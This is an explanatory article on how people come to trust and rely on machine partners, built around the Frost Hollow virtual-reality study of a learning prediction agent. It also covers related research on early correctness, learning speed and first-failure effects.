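# How people come to trust a machine partner: early correctness, learning speed and reliance

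## What trust and reliance mean when a person works with a machine

Trust in automation is a field of research on how people come to depend on the machines they work with, and why they sometimes depend on them too much or too little. Engineers and psychologists began studying it in the 1980s, with factories, cockpits and control rooms in mind. In *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, Wong, Han and colleagues (2025) date the first study specifically about the subject to 1987 and trace the research from there to the AI systems that doctors now consult.

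In an early experiment, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant on a computer, either working its controls by hand or leaving them to automatic controllers. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) describes how each operator completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 10 after each one. Faults disturbed some of the trials. Lee and Moray therefore recorded both what each operator said, as a trust rating, and what the operator did, as a control setting, a distinction that much of the field's vocabulary exists to make.

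### The basic terms

The automatic controller in the juice plant is a simple co-agent: a machine partner that acts or signals alongside a person in a shared task, each with its own view of the situation. (In the Frost Hollow study, by Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *The Frost Hollow Experiments*, the co-agent was a machine that learned to predict a hazard and signalled to a person in virtual reality.)

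Trust is harder to define. Most researchers use the definition in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which calls it "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. The operator of a juice plant would not need to trust its automatic controller if the controller could not fail or if spoiled juice did not matter. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) still opened its chapter on trust with the same wording.

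Other writers have defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the state of being at risk. Lee and See defined it as an attitude, following a model by the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this model, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See kept the two separate because a researcher who defines trust as the behaviour cannot tell whether an operator switched to automatic out of trust or exhaustion.

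Abbass, Petraki and colleagues (2015), in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, argue that people can trust only a partner that has its own understanding of trust, and that they have only confidence in present machines. They offer this as a guiding principle and accept that others will draw the line between trust and confidence elsewhere. The choice of term makes little difference to an experiment, since the ratings and control settings are the same under either name.

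Reliance is what a person does with the machine's output, such as waiting for its cue, adopting its advice or handing it the decision. Some of the literature uses the word more narrowly. In *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) use "reliance" only for taking an alarm's silence to mean that all is well. They use "compliance" for acting because the alarm has sounded, which the broad sense of reliance also covers.

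Lee and See use "trustworthiness" for what the machine can do, and "calibration" for how well the person's trust matches it. Wong and colleagues plot trust and trustworthiness on a graph, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where the diagonal is perfect calibration. An operator whose trust is 0.9 when the controller's trustworthiness is 0.6 is above the diagonal and overtrusts the controller.

Poorly calibrated trust can lead to misuse or disuse. Misuse is relying on a machine beyond its abilities. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is leaving a capable machine idle, as operators in some paper mills did when they rejected automatic controllers.

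Calibrating trust is harder when a machine learns on the job, because its trustworthiness changes. Trust that was appropriate in round five may be much too low by round fifty. Lee and See use "temporal specificity" to describe how closely a person's trust follows such changes. When temporal specificity is low, a person's trust will lag behind a fast-learning partner's improvement, even if that trust is about right on average.

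Well-calibrated trust does not guarantee good joint work, either. The National Academies cite research showing that calibration stops mattering when the person and the machine do well and badly on the same cases. If both do badly on a hard case, a person who correctly distrusts the machine gains nothing by using their own judgment instead. It can also make sense for a person to rely on a machine that does the job worse than they would, if that frees them for something more important.

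### Why people rely without trusting, and trust without relying

In Lee and See's account, trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator dealing with three other alarms may leave the pump on automatic despite having little trust in the controller. Drnec and colleagues report studies in which people said they had little trust in a system but overused it anyway, mostly under heavy workload. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add other motives for reliance that have little to do with trust, such as saving time or finding out what a system can do.

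Drnec and colleagues also describe people who reported high trust but then chose manual control. Sometimes they have no time to switch the automation on, or setting it up is more work than the job itself. Often the reason is self-confidence. Operators in Lee and Moray's work tended to choose manual control when they had little trust in the system and a lot in themselves. Self-confidence can also be very inaccurate. Lee and See mention an experiment in which the automation copied the participants' own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did, but the participants still had more confidence in themselves.

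A person may also trust a machine but still check it, because a mistake would be serious or because they want to learn how it behaves. Lee and Moray saw operators knowingly give up some of the plant's performance to explore it. This curiosity looks like distrust to someone who sees only the control settings. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues conclude from the evidence that trust and reliance generally rise together, but the strength of the link varies widely, which is a good reason to measure both.

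Reliance also affects trust. An operator who runs the pump by hand learns nothing about the automatic controller, so a low opinion of it has no chance to improve. Lee and See think this may be one reason why trust doesn't fully recover when a faulty controller gets better. The effect is weaker for a machine that only points things out, because a person can check whether its cues were right without acting on them. Results from one kind of machine may therefore not apply to the other.

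### What trust rests on, and what can change in an hour

The 1987 study was by Bonnie Muir, who took from the sociologist Bernard Barber the idea that trust is a bundle of expectations. There are three of them. Persistence is the expectation that things will go on behaving as they have, so that a controller which held the temperature steady in one trial will hold it steady in the next. Technical competence is the expectation that the machine will do its job accurately. The last, fiduciary responsibility, is the expectation that the machine will carry out its assigned part even where the person cannot judge the work. Muir wrote the idea as a sum, where E stands for how strongly the person expects each thing:

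trust = E(persistence) + E(competence) + E(responsibility)

In a plain sum, a high score on one expectation makes up for a zero on another. Muir also proposed a version that gives each expectation its own weight and adds terms that multiply expectations together. In that version, competence can count for very little if the machine behaves differently every time.

Lee and Moray divide trust into three parts, according to the kind of information a person has about the machine. Performance is what the machine does, including its record so far. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the person is using it as they intended. The two schemes correspond fairly well. Lee and See match competence with performance, persistence with process, and responsibility with purpose.

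Researchers have disagreed about which of these matters first. Drnec and colleagues hold that trust depends first on the machine's competence and then, once the person has judged that, on its predictability. Muir expected trust to begin with predictability and end in something like faith, but when Muir and Moray tested this, they found the opposite order. Lee and See's explanation is that trust has no fixed stages and people use whatever information they have. Muir and Moray's operators had read what the automation was for before they saw it do anything, so at first they could judge it only by its purpose.

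A third scheme, by Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir, sorts trust by its source. Dispositional trust is a person's general leaning towards or against machines. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, including how hard the task is and how busy or tense the person feels. Learned trust comes from experience with the particular system, and *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes an initial part that the person brings to the first round and a dynamic part that forms during use.

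Only some parts of a person's trust can change within an hour of joint work. Dispositional factors tend to persist, as *Remotely seeing is believing* notes, and initial learned trust forms before the hour starts. Situational trust can shift in minutes, but the reason may be unrelated to the machine, such as the operator being given a second task. Dynamic learned trust is the part that depends on what the machine does, and it can change quickly. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 rounds of a picture-recognition task with an automated aid, and a failure by the aid changed their trust more than a success did.

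Of Lee and Moray's three bases of trust, performance seems the most responsive. When they had operators rate each basis separately, changes in the plant's performance showed most in the performance ratings, while the presence of a fault showed most in the process ratings. Neither showed most in the purpose ratings. That makes sense, because a person learns little about why a pump was built by watching it for an hour.

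### Three ways to record reliance

The simplest way to measure reliance is to count how often a person follows the machine's signal or recommendation. But the person might have done the same thing anyway. A common remedy, which *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* used, is to have people answer alone first, then show them the recommendation, then ask for a final answer.

Only the rounds in which the person and the machine first give different answers show how much the person relies on it. If they agree in 30 rounds out of 40, the researcher has ten useful rounds. Counting how often the person switches in those rounds doesn't separate good switches from bad ones. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts such rounds by who was right. A person who starts out right and switches to the machine's wrong answer has over-relied, and one who starts out wrong and ignores the machine's right answer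 has relied too little. The other two outcomes are keeping a right answer despite bad advice and giving up a wrong one for good advice.

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure partial reliance with the weight of advice, the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an operator guesses that a tank holds 200 litres, sees the machine's estimate of 260, and settles on 215. The operator has moved 15 of the 60 litres between the first guess and the machine's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.25. Ignoring the machine gives 0, and adopting its estimate gives 1.

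The formula can give meaningless weights when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the machine's estimate had been 201, the same final answer of 215 would give a weight of 15. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore dropped rounds in which the gap was under five units and forced the remaining ratios into the range from 0 to 1. The average weight was then 0.41 for advice from a personal AI and 0.44 for advice from a human expert. In the same experiment, a method that pools all the rounds and makes those with large gaps count more gave 0.55 for the human expert. When two studies report different weights, the difference may therefore come more from how they calculated the weights than from their participants.

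In the third method, delegation, the researcher records whether the person hands the job over and for how long. Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues used another simulated pasteurization plant, in which operators could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller. Some operators knew it was a machine, while others believed it was a fellow operator. Trust was a stronger predictor of delegation when people knew they were delegating to a machine. With the supposed human, the decision also depended on how trustworthy people thought they themselves appeared.

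Delegation is probably the closest of these measures to what people mean by depending on something, but it is coarse. Lee and See describe how the feedback loop between trust and use can push people into fully automatic or fully manual control, with little in between. A person who has handed over the whole job also no longer gives a first answer to compare with the machine's. Behaviour alone does not show why a person relied on the machine, so researchers add questionnaires and sometimes bodily signals such as skin conductance, which Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, list among the standard tools.

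### Four answers to what builds reliance

There are four main views of why people start to rely on a machine. The first is that people settle on a machine because of early correctness, meaning that they see it get the first few rounds right. The second is that they come to rely on a machine because of its learning speed, when they watch it become useful within a few rounds. The third is that their trust follows the machine's whole record of successes and failures. The fourth is that people hand over a chore such as counting seconds because they would rather not do it themselves, and come to trust the machine afterwards.

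## The Frost Hollow study: one person and a machine that learns from nothing

The Frost Hollow study offers some support for each of these views. In it, one person spent about ten hours in virtual reality with machine partners that began every trial untrained. Most machines in trust research have fixed abilities, but these became useful during the same few minutes in which the person was deciding whether to depend on them.

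Researchers at DeepMind's office in Edmonton and at the University of Alberta described the experiment in two papers. *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents* (Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues, 2021) reported it on its own as a pilot study. Pilarski and colleagues then published it alongside simulations in which both partners were machines. Both papers compare the co-agent to a wristwatch that has to learn, while its owner is already wearing it, when some irregular event will next happen. People trust an ordinary watch because it has been right so far, but the owner of this one has only a short record to judge it by, and its early predictions are poor.

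### The task and the price of leaving early

The participant stood in a virtual snowy forest clearing and could walk around it within a real space about three metres wide and two deep. A warm patch 0.165 metres in radius lay at the centre. He gained 0.1875 units of heat a second while he stood in it, so filling the 5.0-unit gauge took 26.67 seconds. He could then raise a controller above his head to turn the heat into a point, which he could not lose.

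The hazard was a cold wind that came about every 20 seconds and blew for four. While it blew, anyone within a metre of the centre lost 25 units of heat a second, which emptied a full gauge in a fifth of a second. Anyone further out kept their heat but gained none.

The wind followed one of three patterns. In fixed trials, the calm gap between gusts stayed the same. In drifting trials, each gap differed from the one before by up to two seconds. In random trials, the computer picked a new gap of between 12 and 22 seconds each time.

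The participant could count in his head but could not use a clock. To make counting hard, the researchers played birdsong at irregular moments over a wind noise that repeated every seven seconds. They also hid the heat gauge until it was nine-tenths full.

A person who doesn't trust the cue has to leave early to be safe, which costs heat. Take a calm gap of 16 seconds, and assume that the person keeps all their heat outside the patch and is back in it the moment the wind stops:

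staying to the end: 16 × 0.1875 = 3.00 units

leaving 3 seconds early: 13 × 0.1875 = 2.44 units

Two full gaps give 6.0 units, which is more than enough for a point. Two shortened gaps give 4.88, which is just too little, so the participant needs a third gap. Anyone who leaves before 2.67 seconds in every gap cannot fill the gauge in two. Walking makes the timing tighter, because at his usual speed the participant took nearly a second to get from the edge of the patch to safety, and as long to get back. That leaves less than a second to spare in each gap.

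Staying too long is much worse, though. With three seconds to go, a person holding 2.44 units can stay and either gain another 0.56 or lose everything. If only heat matters, staying is the better choice on average only when the chance of being caught is below about 19 per cent. So it makes sense to be cautious with an untested partner, and a reliable cue is useful.

### How the co-agent learned to give its cue

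The co-agent received one piece of information, whether the wind was blowing. It had one possible output, a vibration in the participant's right-hand controller. (The left-hand controller vibrated while the wind blew.)

To keep time, the co-agent divided the period since the last gust into 40 boxes, with one box active at any moment. Each box had a number, called its weight, which started at zero. Between gusts, the co-agent's prediction was the weight of the active box.

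The thing it predicted was a general value function. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error, a value function is an estimate of how much reward is still to come. A general value function estimates the future total of any signal the designer chooses. In Frost Hollow the signal C was 1 while the wind blew and 0 while it was calm:

V = expected value of (C₁ + γC₂ + γ²C₃ + …)

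C₁ is the signal one step from now, C₂ is the signal two steps from now, and so on. The discount γ was 0.99, so each step into the future counted one per cent less than the step before it. A distant gust adds almost nothing to V, and V rises as the gust gets closer.

The co-agent could not wait for the whole future to arrive before correcting itself. It used temporal-difference learning, which compares each prediction with the one that follows it:

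error = C + γ × (new prediction) − (old prediction)

Suppose the prediction is 6 and rises to 8 one step later, while the air is still calm. The error is 0 + 0.99 × 8 − 6 = 1.92, so the old prediction was too low. The co-agent then raises the weights of recently active boxes, most of all those that were active longest and most recently. Over several gusts, high weights spread backwards from the boxes active during the wind to those active just before it.

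In the last step, the controller vibrated whenever the prediction was above a fixed threshold of 10. If the co-agent updated at the same rate as the environment, about once every 8 milliseconds, a four-second gust lasted 500 steps. A perfect prediction would then reach about 99 as the gust began, having passed 10 a little under two seconds earlier.

Pilarski and colleagues call this arrangement Pavlovian signalling, in which a fixed rule turns a learned prediction into a signal for some other decision-maker. The name comes from Ivan Pavlov's dogs, which learned to expect food at the sound of a bell and salivated before it came. The dogs' response stayed the same, and learning changed only its timing. In the same way, the co-agent's learning could change when the controller vibrated but not what the vibration meant. The researchers saw this as intermediate between signals that an engineer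 designs by hand and a language that two agents work out together.

### Why one co-agent was useful sooner

The participant worked with two co-agents that differed only in the width of their boxes. In the bit cascade, every box lasted half a second. In the tile-coded trace, the boxes were narrow just after a gust and widened with time, because an exponentially decaying quantity set their edges. Again assuming 8-millisecond steps, the published settings give a first box of about a tenth of a second. The last box opens nearly 15 seconds after a gust and stays active until the next gust is over.

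With a 16-second gap, the bit cascade spreads a gust over eight boxes. Each box is active for only half a second per cycle, so its weight grows slowly, and the weights of the boxes just before the gust can rise only after those of the later boxes have. In the tile-coded trace, one wide box covers both the end of the calm and the gust. Every moment of wind raises the same weight, and because the box is already active before the wind starts, the raised weight produces a warning before the next gust.

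Irregular timing made the difference larger. Pilarski and colleagues show a trial with random timing in which the third gust came much later than the first two. By then the bit cascade had moved into boxes that had never been active, so their weights were still zero, while the tile-coded trace was in a wide box it had already used.

A wide box has a single weight, so the prediction can't distinguish a gust one second away from a gust slightly further off. The bit cascade's half-second boxes can each settle at their own correct value, so although it learned more slowly than the tile-coded trace, its predictions eventually followed the true curve more closely.

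The size of the head start depended partly on tuning. The researchers chose the threshold and the box widths so that both co-agents would give roughly equal notice late in a trial. They think a lower threshold or wider boxes would probably have made the bit cascade useful earlier.

Their simulations gave a different result. A reinforcement-learning program replaced the person and moved along a line of seven positions. In the harder version of the task, it earned nothing without a co-agent. It did better with the bit cascade than with the tile-coded trace when the hazard was regular, and about equally well with either when the hazard was irregular. Pilarski and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how much the receiver of the signal can work out for itself. Practice time may be a simpler explanation. The program had up to five million steps to learn, so a slow start would hardly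 matter, but it matters a lot in a five-minute trial.

### Ninety trials with one person

The participant completed ten sessions over a month, each with nine five-minute trials. Every session covered all nine combinations of the three wind patterns and three partner conditions (no co-agent, the bit cascade and the tile-coded trace), giving ten trials per combination. The researchers reset all the weights to zero before each trial, so he started with an untrained co-agent in each of the 60 trials, out of 90, that included one.

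Pandemic restrictions kept the team from recruiting outsiders, so the participant was one of its own members, a 40-year-old man who knew in detail how both co-agents worked. To stop him from recognising trials, his colleagues hid their order and varied the starting gap in fixed and drifting trials from about 12 to 20 seconds. He saw no data until the analysis was finished. One colleague analysed the measurements and another the participant's written notes, and they compared results only afterwards.

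One strength of the design is that the participant's behaviour could not make the co-agent better or worse, because the wind kept to its schedule whatever he did and the co-agent learned only from the wind. He could also judge the co-agent without acting on its vibrations, because even when he ignored one, he would notice whether the wind came soon after.

### What he did with the cues

A cue was useful only if it left the participant enough time to walk out of the wind. Both papers set the minimum at 0.89 seconds. Pilarski and colleagues also give 0.89 metres per second as his average walking speed, but the two figures do not quite agree, since walking a full metre at that speed takes 1.12 seconds. The minimum also leaves out his reaction time, so it is probably a little too short, but the researchers applied it to both co-agents.

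In fixed trials, where a gust came every 20 seconds, the tile-coded trace gave reliably useful cues by this standard after the second gust, about 40 seconds into the trial. The bit cascade did so only after the sixth or seventh gust, after two minutes or more.

His movements followed the same pattern. With the tile-coded trace, he nearly always left the warm patch after the cue, and in fixed trials he was doing so by the second or third gust. With the bit cascade in fixed trials, he relied on his own count and left before the cue. In drifting and random trials, he eventually moved after the cue with either co-agent, but more readily with the tile-coded trace.

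The time between cue and departure changes when the cue moves, even if the person does nothing differently, so it is not a direct measure of reliance. If he always left 1.5 seconds before the wind, purely by counting, he would seem to have waited for a cue that came 2.5 seconds before the wind and to have ignored one that came half a second before. The moment he left, measured against the wind, hardly differed between partners. The tests found a few significant differences, but Pilarski and colleagues judged them too small to matter in practice. Some of the gap between the two co-agents, perhaps a large part, may therefore come from the timing of the cues. The researchers say that the charts alone cannot show how he was using either signal.

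A single trial may be better evidence that he sometimes depended on the cue. In this random trial with the bit cascade, the first useful cue came at the fourth gust. The cues were then unreliable for five of the next six gusts, and the wind hit him several times. By the eleventh gust he had gone back to his own count and was leaving so early that he wasted much of the calm.

The overall scores show less. The researchers compared the three partners on points, on time spent in the wind and on heat gained, which reflects time spent in the warm patch:

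| Wind pattern | Points | Time in the wind | Heat gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No significant difference | Less with either co-agent than alone | No significant difference |
| Drifting | No significant difference | No significant difference | Less with the tile-coded trace than with the bit cascade |
| Random | No significant difference | Less with the tile-coded trace than with the bit cascade or alone | Less with the tile-coded trace than with the bit cascade or alone |

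Points are a coarse measure. With 16-second gaps, even perfect timing and instant walking would earn only nine points per trial, and with ten trials per combination, a modest benefit could easily go unnoticed. The co-agents may therefore have helped even though the study found no difference in points.

The other two columns suggest that he played more safely with the tile-coded trace when the wind was irregular, which seems strange if he trusted this partner more. Brenneis and colleagues suggest that trust let him choose his strategy freely, cautious at some times and bold at others. But extra trust isn't needed to explain the result, because a person who follows an early cue will leave a little early, which adds up to less heat and fewer hits over a whole trial.

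His boldness showed in what he called racing the pulse, which meant staying after the cue to finish filling a nearly full gauge. He banked a point between the cue and the wind 14 times, 13 of them with the tile-coded trace. Both papers point out that he had time to race with the tile-coded trace but rarely with the bit cascade, because only the tile-coded trace gave him more notice than he needed to get out. Risking a nearly full gauge on his sense of how long he had left looks like strong trust, but the comparison between the two partners would be evidence of trust only if it were limited to cues that came with equal notice.

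### What he wrote about trust

After each session the participant wrote notes, guided by a list of questions. He wrote that he came to trust the co-agent quickly "when it learned fast". He also reported trusting a co-agent more when it was demonstrably correct early in the trial, meaning that the wind came soon after he felt the cue.

These remarks point to both learning speed and early correctness, and the study cannot separate the two because a co-agent that starts from zero can be right early only by learning fast. Adding a co-agent trained beforehand could separate them, since it would be right from the first gust and the person would never see it improve. Brenneis and colleagues recommended a pre-trained co-agent as a baseline for future work, but the pilot did not have one.

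They also wrote that "fast learning appears to be more important than accuracy" for the development of trust. They made this claim conditional on later studies confirming, with a direct measure, that people trust the tile-coded trace more. "Accuracy" here means only how closely the prediction follows the ideal curve, which the participant could not feel. He could feel whether the vibration came in time, and the tile-coded trace did better on timing for much of each trial. Someone who preferred the more useful cue would have behaved the same way.

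The notes are more informative about the uses he found for the cue. When it came too late to act on, he compared it with his own count and used it "as a checksum", a programmer's term for a number that reveals copying errors. This may explain an odd result in the fixed trials. He didn't wait for the bit cascade's cue, but he still spent less time in the wind than when he was alone. (With ten trials and a p-value of 0.043, chance is another possible explanation.)

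He also used the cue to work out which wind pattern he was facing, and described the co-agent as "off-board memory". In later sessions he stopped trying to identify the pattern and went by the interval between cue and wind, which gave him a sense of whether the hazard was coming closer or receding. Once a co-agent was trained, he felt it gave him "a lower bound of safety" from which to choose his risks.

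A tally of how often he waited for the vibration would miss nearly all of this. Checking one's own count against the machine's cue is reliance under the broad definition, but it is also a way to check the machine. The notes also touch on effort and attention. He sometimes found that he had stopped counting without deciding to, and the researchers suspected that people stop thinking about trust once they have it.

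### How much weight the notes can bear

The participant wrote the question about quick trust himself, and it assumes that trust sometimes came quickly. Another of his questions asked what he expected of the co-agents' learning times. He was an expert in learning machines and was thinking about learning speed, so "when it learned fast" may describe what he felt or what he expected to feel.

He wrote the notes once per session, after six trials with co-agents and three without, so none of his remarks can be matched with certainty to the tile-coded trace or the bit cascade. The link between what he wrote and how he moved is a plausible inference. The colleague who interpreted the notes knew him well, which the researchers list among the study's weaknesses.

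The study did not measure trust directly. A trust rating after each trial, as in Lee and Moray's juice plant experiment, would have shown whether the participant reported more trust in one co-agent than in the other. The statistical tests on his departures also treated each gust as independent. Gusts in the same trial share a partner and a recent history, so the tests probably overstate the strength of the evidence.

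Other people may react differently. Someone new to the task would be learning it at the same time as the co-agent, and Brenneis and colleagues expected this to affect trust but did not predict whether it would raise or lower it. A newcomer might also think the controller was broken when it stayed silent during the first few gusts, whereas the participant knew the silence meant that the weights were still low.

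### What the group did next

The researchers called for a study with more participants, more varied experience and direct measures of trust. They also proposed a co-agent that would adjust its own boxes, so that it could learn quickly at first and still become accurate later.

The larger study does not seem to have been published. *Learning to Partner* (Parker, 2024), a doctoral thesis by the team member who had analysed the notes, reprints the pilot as a chapter and lists the group's related papers, but the list includes no larger Frost Hollow study. DeepMind announced in January 2023 that it would close its Edmonton office, according to Global News' *DeepMind confirms AI research office closing in Edmonton* (2023). Eight of the pilot's ten authors had been affiliated with that office. The closure may be why no larger study appeared, but that is a guess.

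The work continued at the University of Alberta, mainly on artificial limbs. Pilarski's *Re-thinking How Humans Collaborate with Intelligent Machines* lists Pavlovian signalling alongside two related frameworks. One is communicative capital, the idea that a person and a device build up a means of communicating by working together. The other is joint action, which treats the person and the device as partners in a single movement.

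One of the later experiments exposed a problem that Frost Hollow had avoided. In *Continually Learned Pavlovian Signalling Without Forgetting for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Control*, Parker, Dawson and Pilarski (2023) had a person steer a robot arm from side to side between two walls without touching them. The person faced away from the arm and wore headphones, so the only guide was a sound that played when the learner predicted contact. When the warnings worked, the arm stopped hitting the walls. The learner then got no more evidence of the walls, so its predictions fell below the threshold for playing the sound, and the arm hit a wall again.

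In Frost Hollow the wind blew whether or not anyone was standing in it, so the machine kept receiving evidence even when its warnings worked. With the arm, a person who relied on good cues would reduce that evidence and gradually make the cues worse, so early correctness would be a poor guide to later performance.

Parker and colleagues had expected off-policy learning, a method that can learn about one way of behaving while the machine follows another, to stop the forgetting, but it did not. Reading the prediction from a position slightly ahead of the arm worked better, because the arm seldom reached that position and so did not overwrite what the learner had stored there. When a program steered the arm, looking two boxes ahead prevented any contact after the first one on each side. A human driver was slower and less regular, and still hit a wall once with a look-ahead of four boxes. This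 study, too, had only one human participant.

The final experiment in the thesis is the group's closest thing to a multi-person follow-up. Parker asked 16 able-bodied people to wear a simulated prosthetic hand and move a soft cup across a table without crushing it. All of them first did the task with no warnings. Eight then heard a warning sound whenever the measured load on the hand passed a set level. For the other eight, the sound played when a learned prediction of the load passed the same level. The learner needed examples of crushed cups before it could predict them. About one movement in five was a deliberate crush at the experimenter's request, which supplied those examples. Parker recorded movement and gaze, and interviewed each person after each condition.

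The group with direct warnings did the task faster. The learned warnings were absent at first and less useful overall, but the people who received them did not ignore them or reject the device, and small differences in their gaze and timing may have reflected slightly more confidence. According to the University of Alberta's *Can you really collaborate with a robot?* (2024), users liked the learning hand better because, in Parker's words, "they focused on its growth".

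People came to like the learning hand even though it was no help at the start, which fits poorly with the idea that a machine has to be right early. But each person tried only one kind of warning, so nobody compared the two, and with eight people in a group, a few enthusiasts could shift the overall impression. Liking a device is also different from depending on it, and the participant in Frost Hollow relied on his own count for as long as the bit cascade's cues came too late. Parker was not ready to call what the 16 people felt "trust".

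## The view that early correctness sets trust

The participant in the Frost Hollow study wrote that he trusted a co-agent more when it was correct early in the trial. Some researchers think people generally come to depend on machines this way. The first few outcomes shape how people interpret later ones. A machine that starts well can then make some mistakes without losing much trust, while one that starts badly has to do far better to earn the same trust.

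Early rounds probably affect trust more than later ones. People know least about a machine when they start using it, so they learn more from each outcome. They also watch it most closely then, because they have not yet decided how much checking it needs. Once they have decided, they see less evidence of how well it works, whether they hand over the job or go back to doing it by hand.

### How a first impression could last

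The most common explanation is anchoring. When people estimate a quantity, a number they have just seen pulls their estimate towards it, even if the number is irrelevant. Similarly, an opinion of the machine formed in the first few rounds could be a starting point that people later adjust too little.

Researchers also use "anchoring" for a shorter-lived effect. Collins's *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* discusses experiments by Rastogi and colleagues on whether people stop considering alternatives once they have seen the machine's answer. The anchor in that case is the answer to a single problem, whereas a first impression of the machine would affect every problem that follows.

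A simple updating rule makes the claim about first impressions more precise. Suppose that a person's trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves part of the way towards each new outcome, which counts as 1 if the machine was right and 0 if it was wrong:

new trust = old trust + w × (outcome − old trust)

Whether early or late outcomes count for more depends on w, the size of the step. If w is 1 in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on, trust equals the share of rounds the machine got right, and the order makes no difference. If w stays at 0.3, the latest outcome has 30 per cent of the weight and older ones fade, which psychologists call a recency effect. A primacy effect, in which early outcomes count for more, needs steps that shrink faster than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. With steps of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the first outcome still has 55 per cent of the weight after ten rounds. Biswas,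 Erlei and Gadiraju note in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) that Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's model of belief adjustment also explains both effects by the weights people give to early and late evidence.

The steps might shrink that fast because people look for evidence that fits what they already think, or interpret evidence to fit it. They may dismiss a late cue as a fluke if they think well of a co-agent, or a well-timed cue as luck if they think badly of it. *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) links this habit to anchoring and to people's reluctance to reopen a decision.

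A person's early mental model, meaning their idea of what the machine can do and where it goes wrong, could have a similar effect. If the first few tasks happen to be the ones the machine does worst, the person may conclude that it is bad at everything and never give it the tasks it does well. A single trust rating would not show which abilities the person had misjudged.

### The first failure

People often seem to lose more trust in a machine after its first mistake than after later ones. The usual explanation of this first-failure effect is that people start out assuming automation works perfectly, an idea that *Learning From the Slips of Others* (de Visser, Beatty and colleagues, 2018) reports from earlier theories of trust. The first error disproves the assumption, and people learn little more from a second. This could also explain some algorithm aversion, in which people rely less on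 an algorithm than on a human adviser who is no better, often after seeing the algorithm err.

The idea that people expect machines to be perfect does not fit easily with the view that early correctness sets trust. If the first few rounds fix people's impression of a machine, a long run of right answers should limit how much trust they lose when it makes a mistake. But if people expect perfection, the run does not limit that loss, and it may even strengthen the expectation before the mistake breaks it.

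Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada (2022), in *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners*, measured how people's trust in a partner changed as it answered correctly and then made errors. They recruited 258 people online in Japan and analysed data from 156. Each person solved 36 problems, either doing mental arithmetic or naming the emotion on a face, after seeing a partner's answer. The researchers introduced the partner as an AI, a robot or a human. It got the first 12 problems right, the next 12 wrong and the last 12 right. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 before they started and after every four problems.

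Before the arithmetic task, people trusted the AI more than the human, although they had not seen either one work. Across both tasks, people trusted the AI more during the first 12 problems, but it lost more trust than the human when the errors began. After that, trust in the two partners no longer differed significantly.

These results fit the idea of a broken assumption, but trust in the AI also started higher, so it had more room to drop. The first rating after the errors began came after four wrong answers in a row, so it does not isolate the effect of the first error. Everyone saw the successes and errors in the same order, so the experiment could not show an order effect. The researchers compared ratings of trust and did not measure reliance.

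Robinette and Wagner (2015), in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, came closer to isolating the effect of a single failure. They varied how well a robot guided people through a navigation task, then looked at their trust in a second round. One failure caused a significant loss of trust. However, the people who saw the failure had also seen a worse record overall, which would lower the trust of anyone who judged the robot only by that record.

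### The same record in a different order

To test whether timing itself matters, researchers have to keep the number of successes and failures the same and change only their order. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) did this in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust and the Impact*, using a simulated classifier that labelled pictures of insects and spiders. They analysed the responses of 111 people, about half of whom had studied entomology for at least a year. Everyone saw the same 40 pictures, 19 labelled correctly and 21 incorrectly. Some people saw all the correct labels first, and the others saw all the incorrect ones first. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five pictures.

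The order made no significant difference to the novices, who overestimated the classifier's accuracy either way, probably because they could not tell which labels were wrong. Early correctness can affect people only if they see that the machine is right.

The order of the labels did affect the experts' trust. Those who saw the right labels first started with high trust, which then fell. Those who saw the wrong labels first started with low trust, which rose only slightly. Of the 27 experts who saw the wrong labels first, only 8 said their trust had grown, although the last 19 labels were all correct. Another 11 expressed strong distrust, and 5 said their trust had fallen. One of them noticed that the classifier had become much more accurate but wrote that its earlier mistakes "were too scandalous".

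Early errors had a lasting effect on trust, but early correct labels did much less to protect it. Of the 28 experts who first saw 19 correct labels in a row, 21 said they lowered their trust once the errors came. These results are better evidence that early failure prevents trust than that early correctness secures it.

The size of the effect is hard to judge because one of the main comparisons used each person's average over all eight ratings. That average depends on the order of the labels even if first impressions have no influence. Suppose each person reports the share of labels that have been right so far. The eight reports average 0.80 if the right labels come first and 0.17 if the wrong labels come first, although the final report is 0.475 in both cases.

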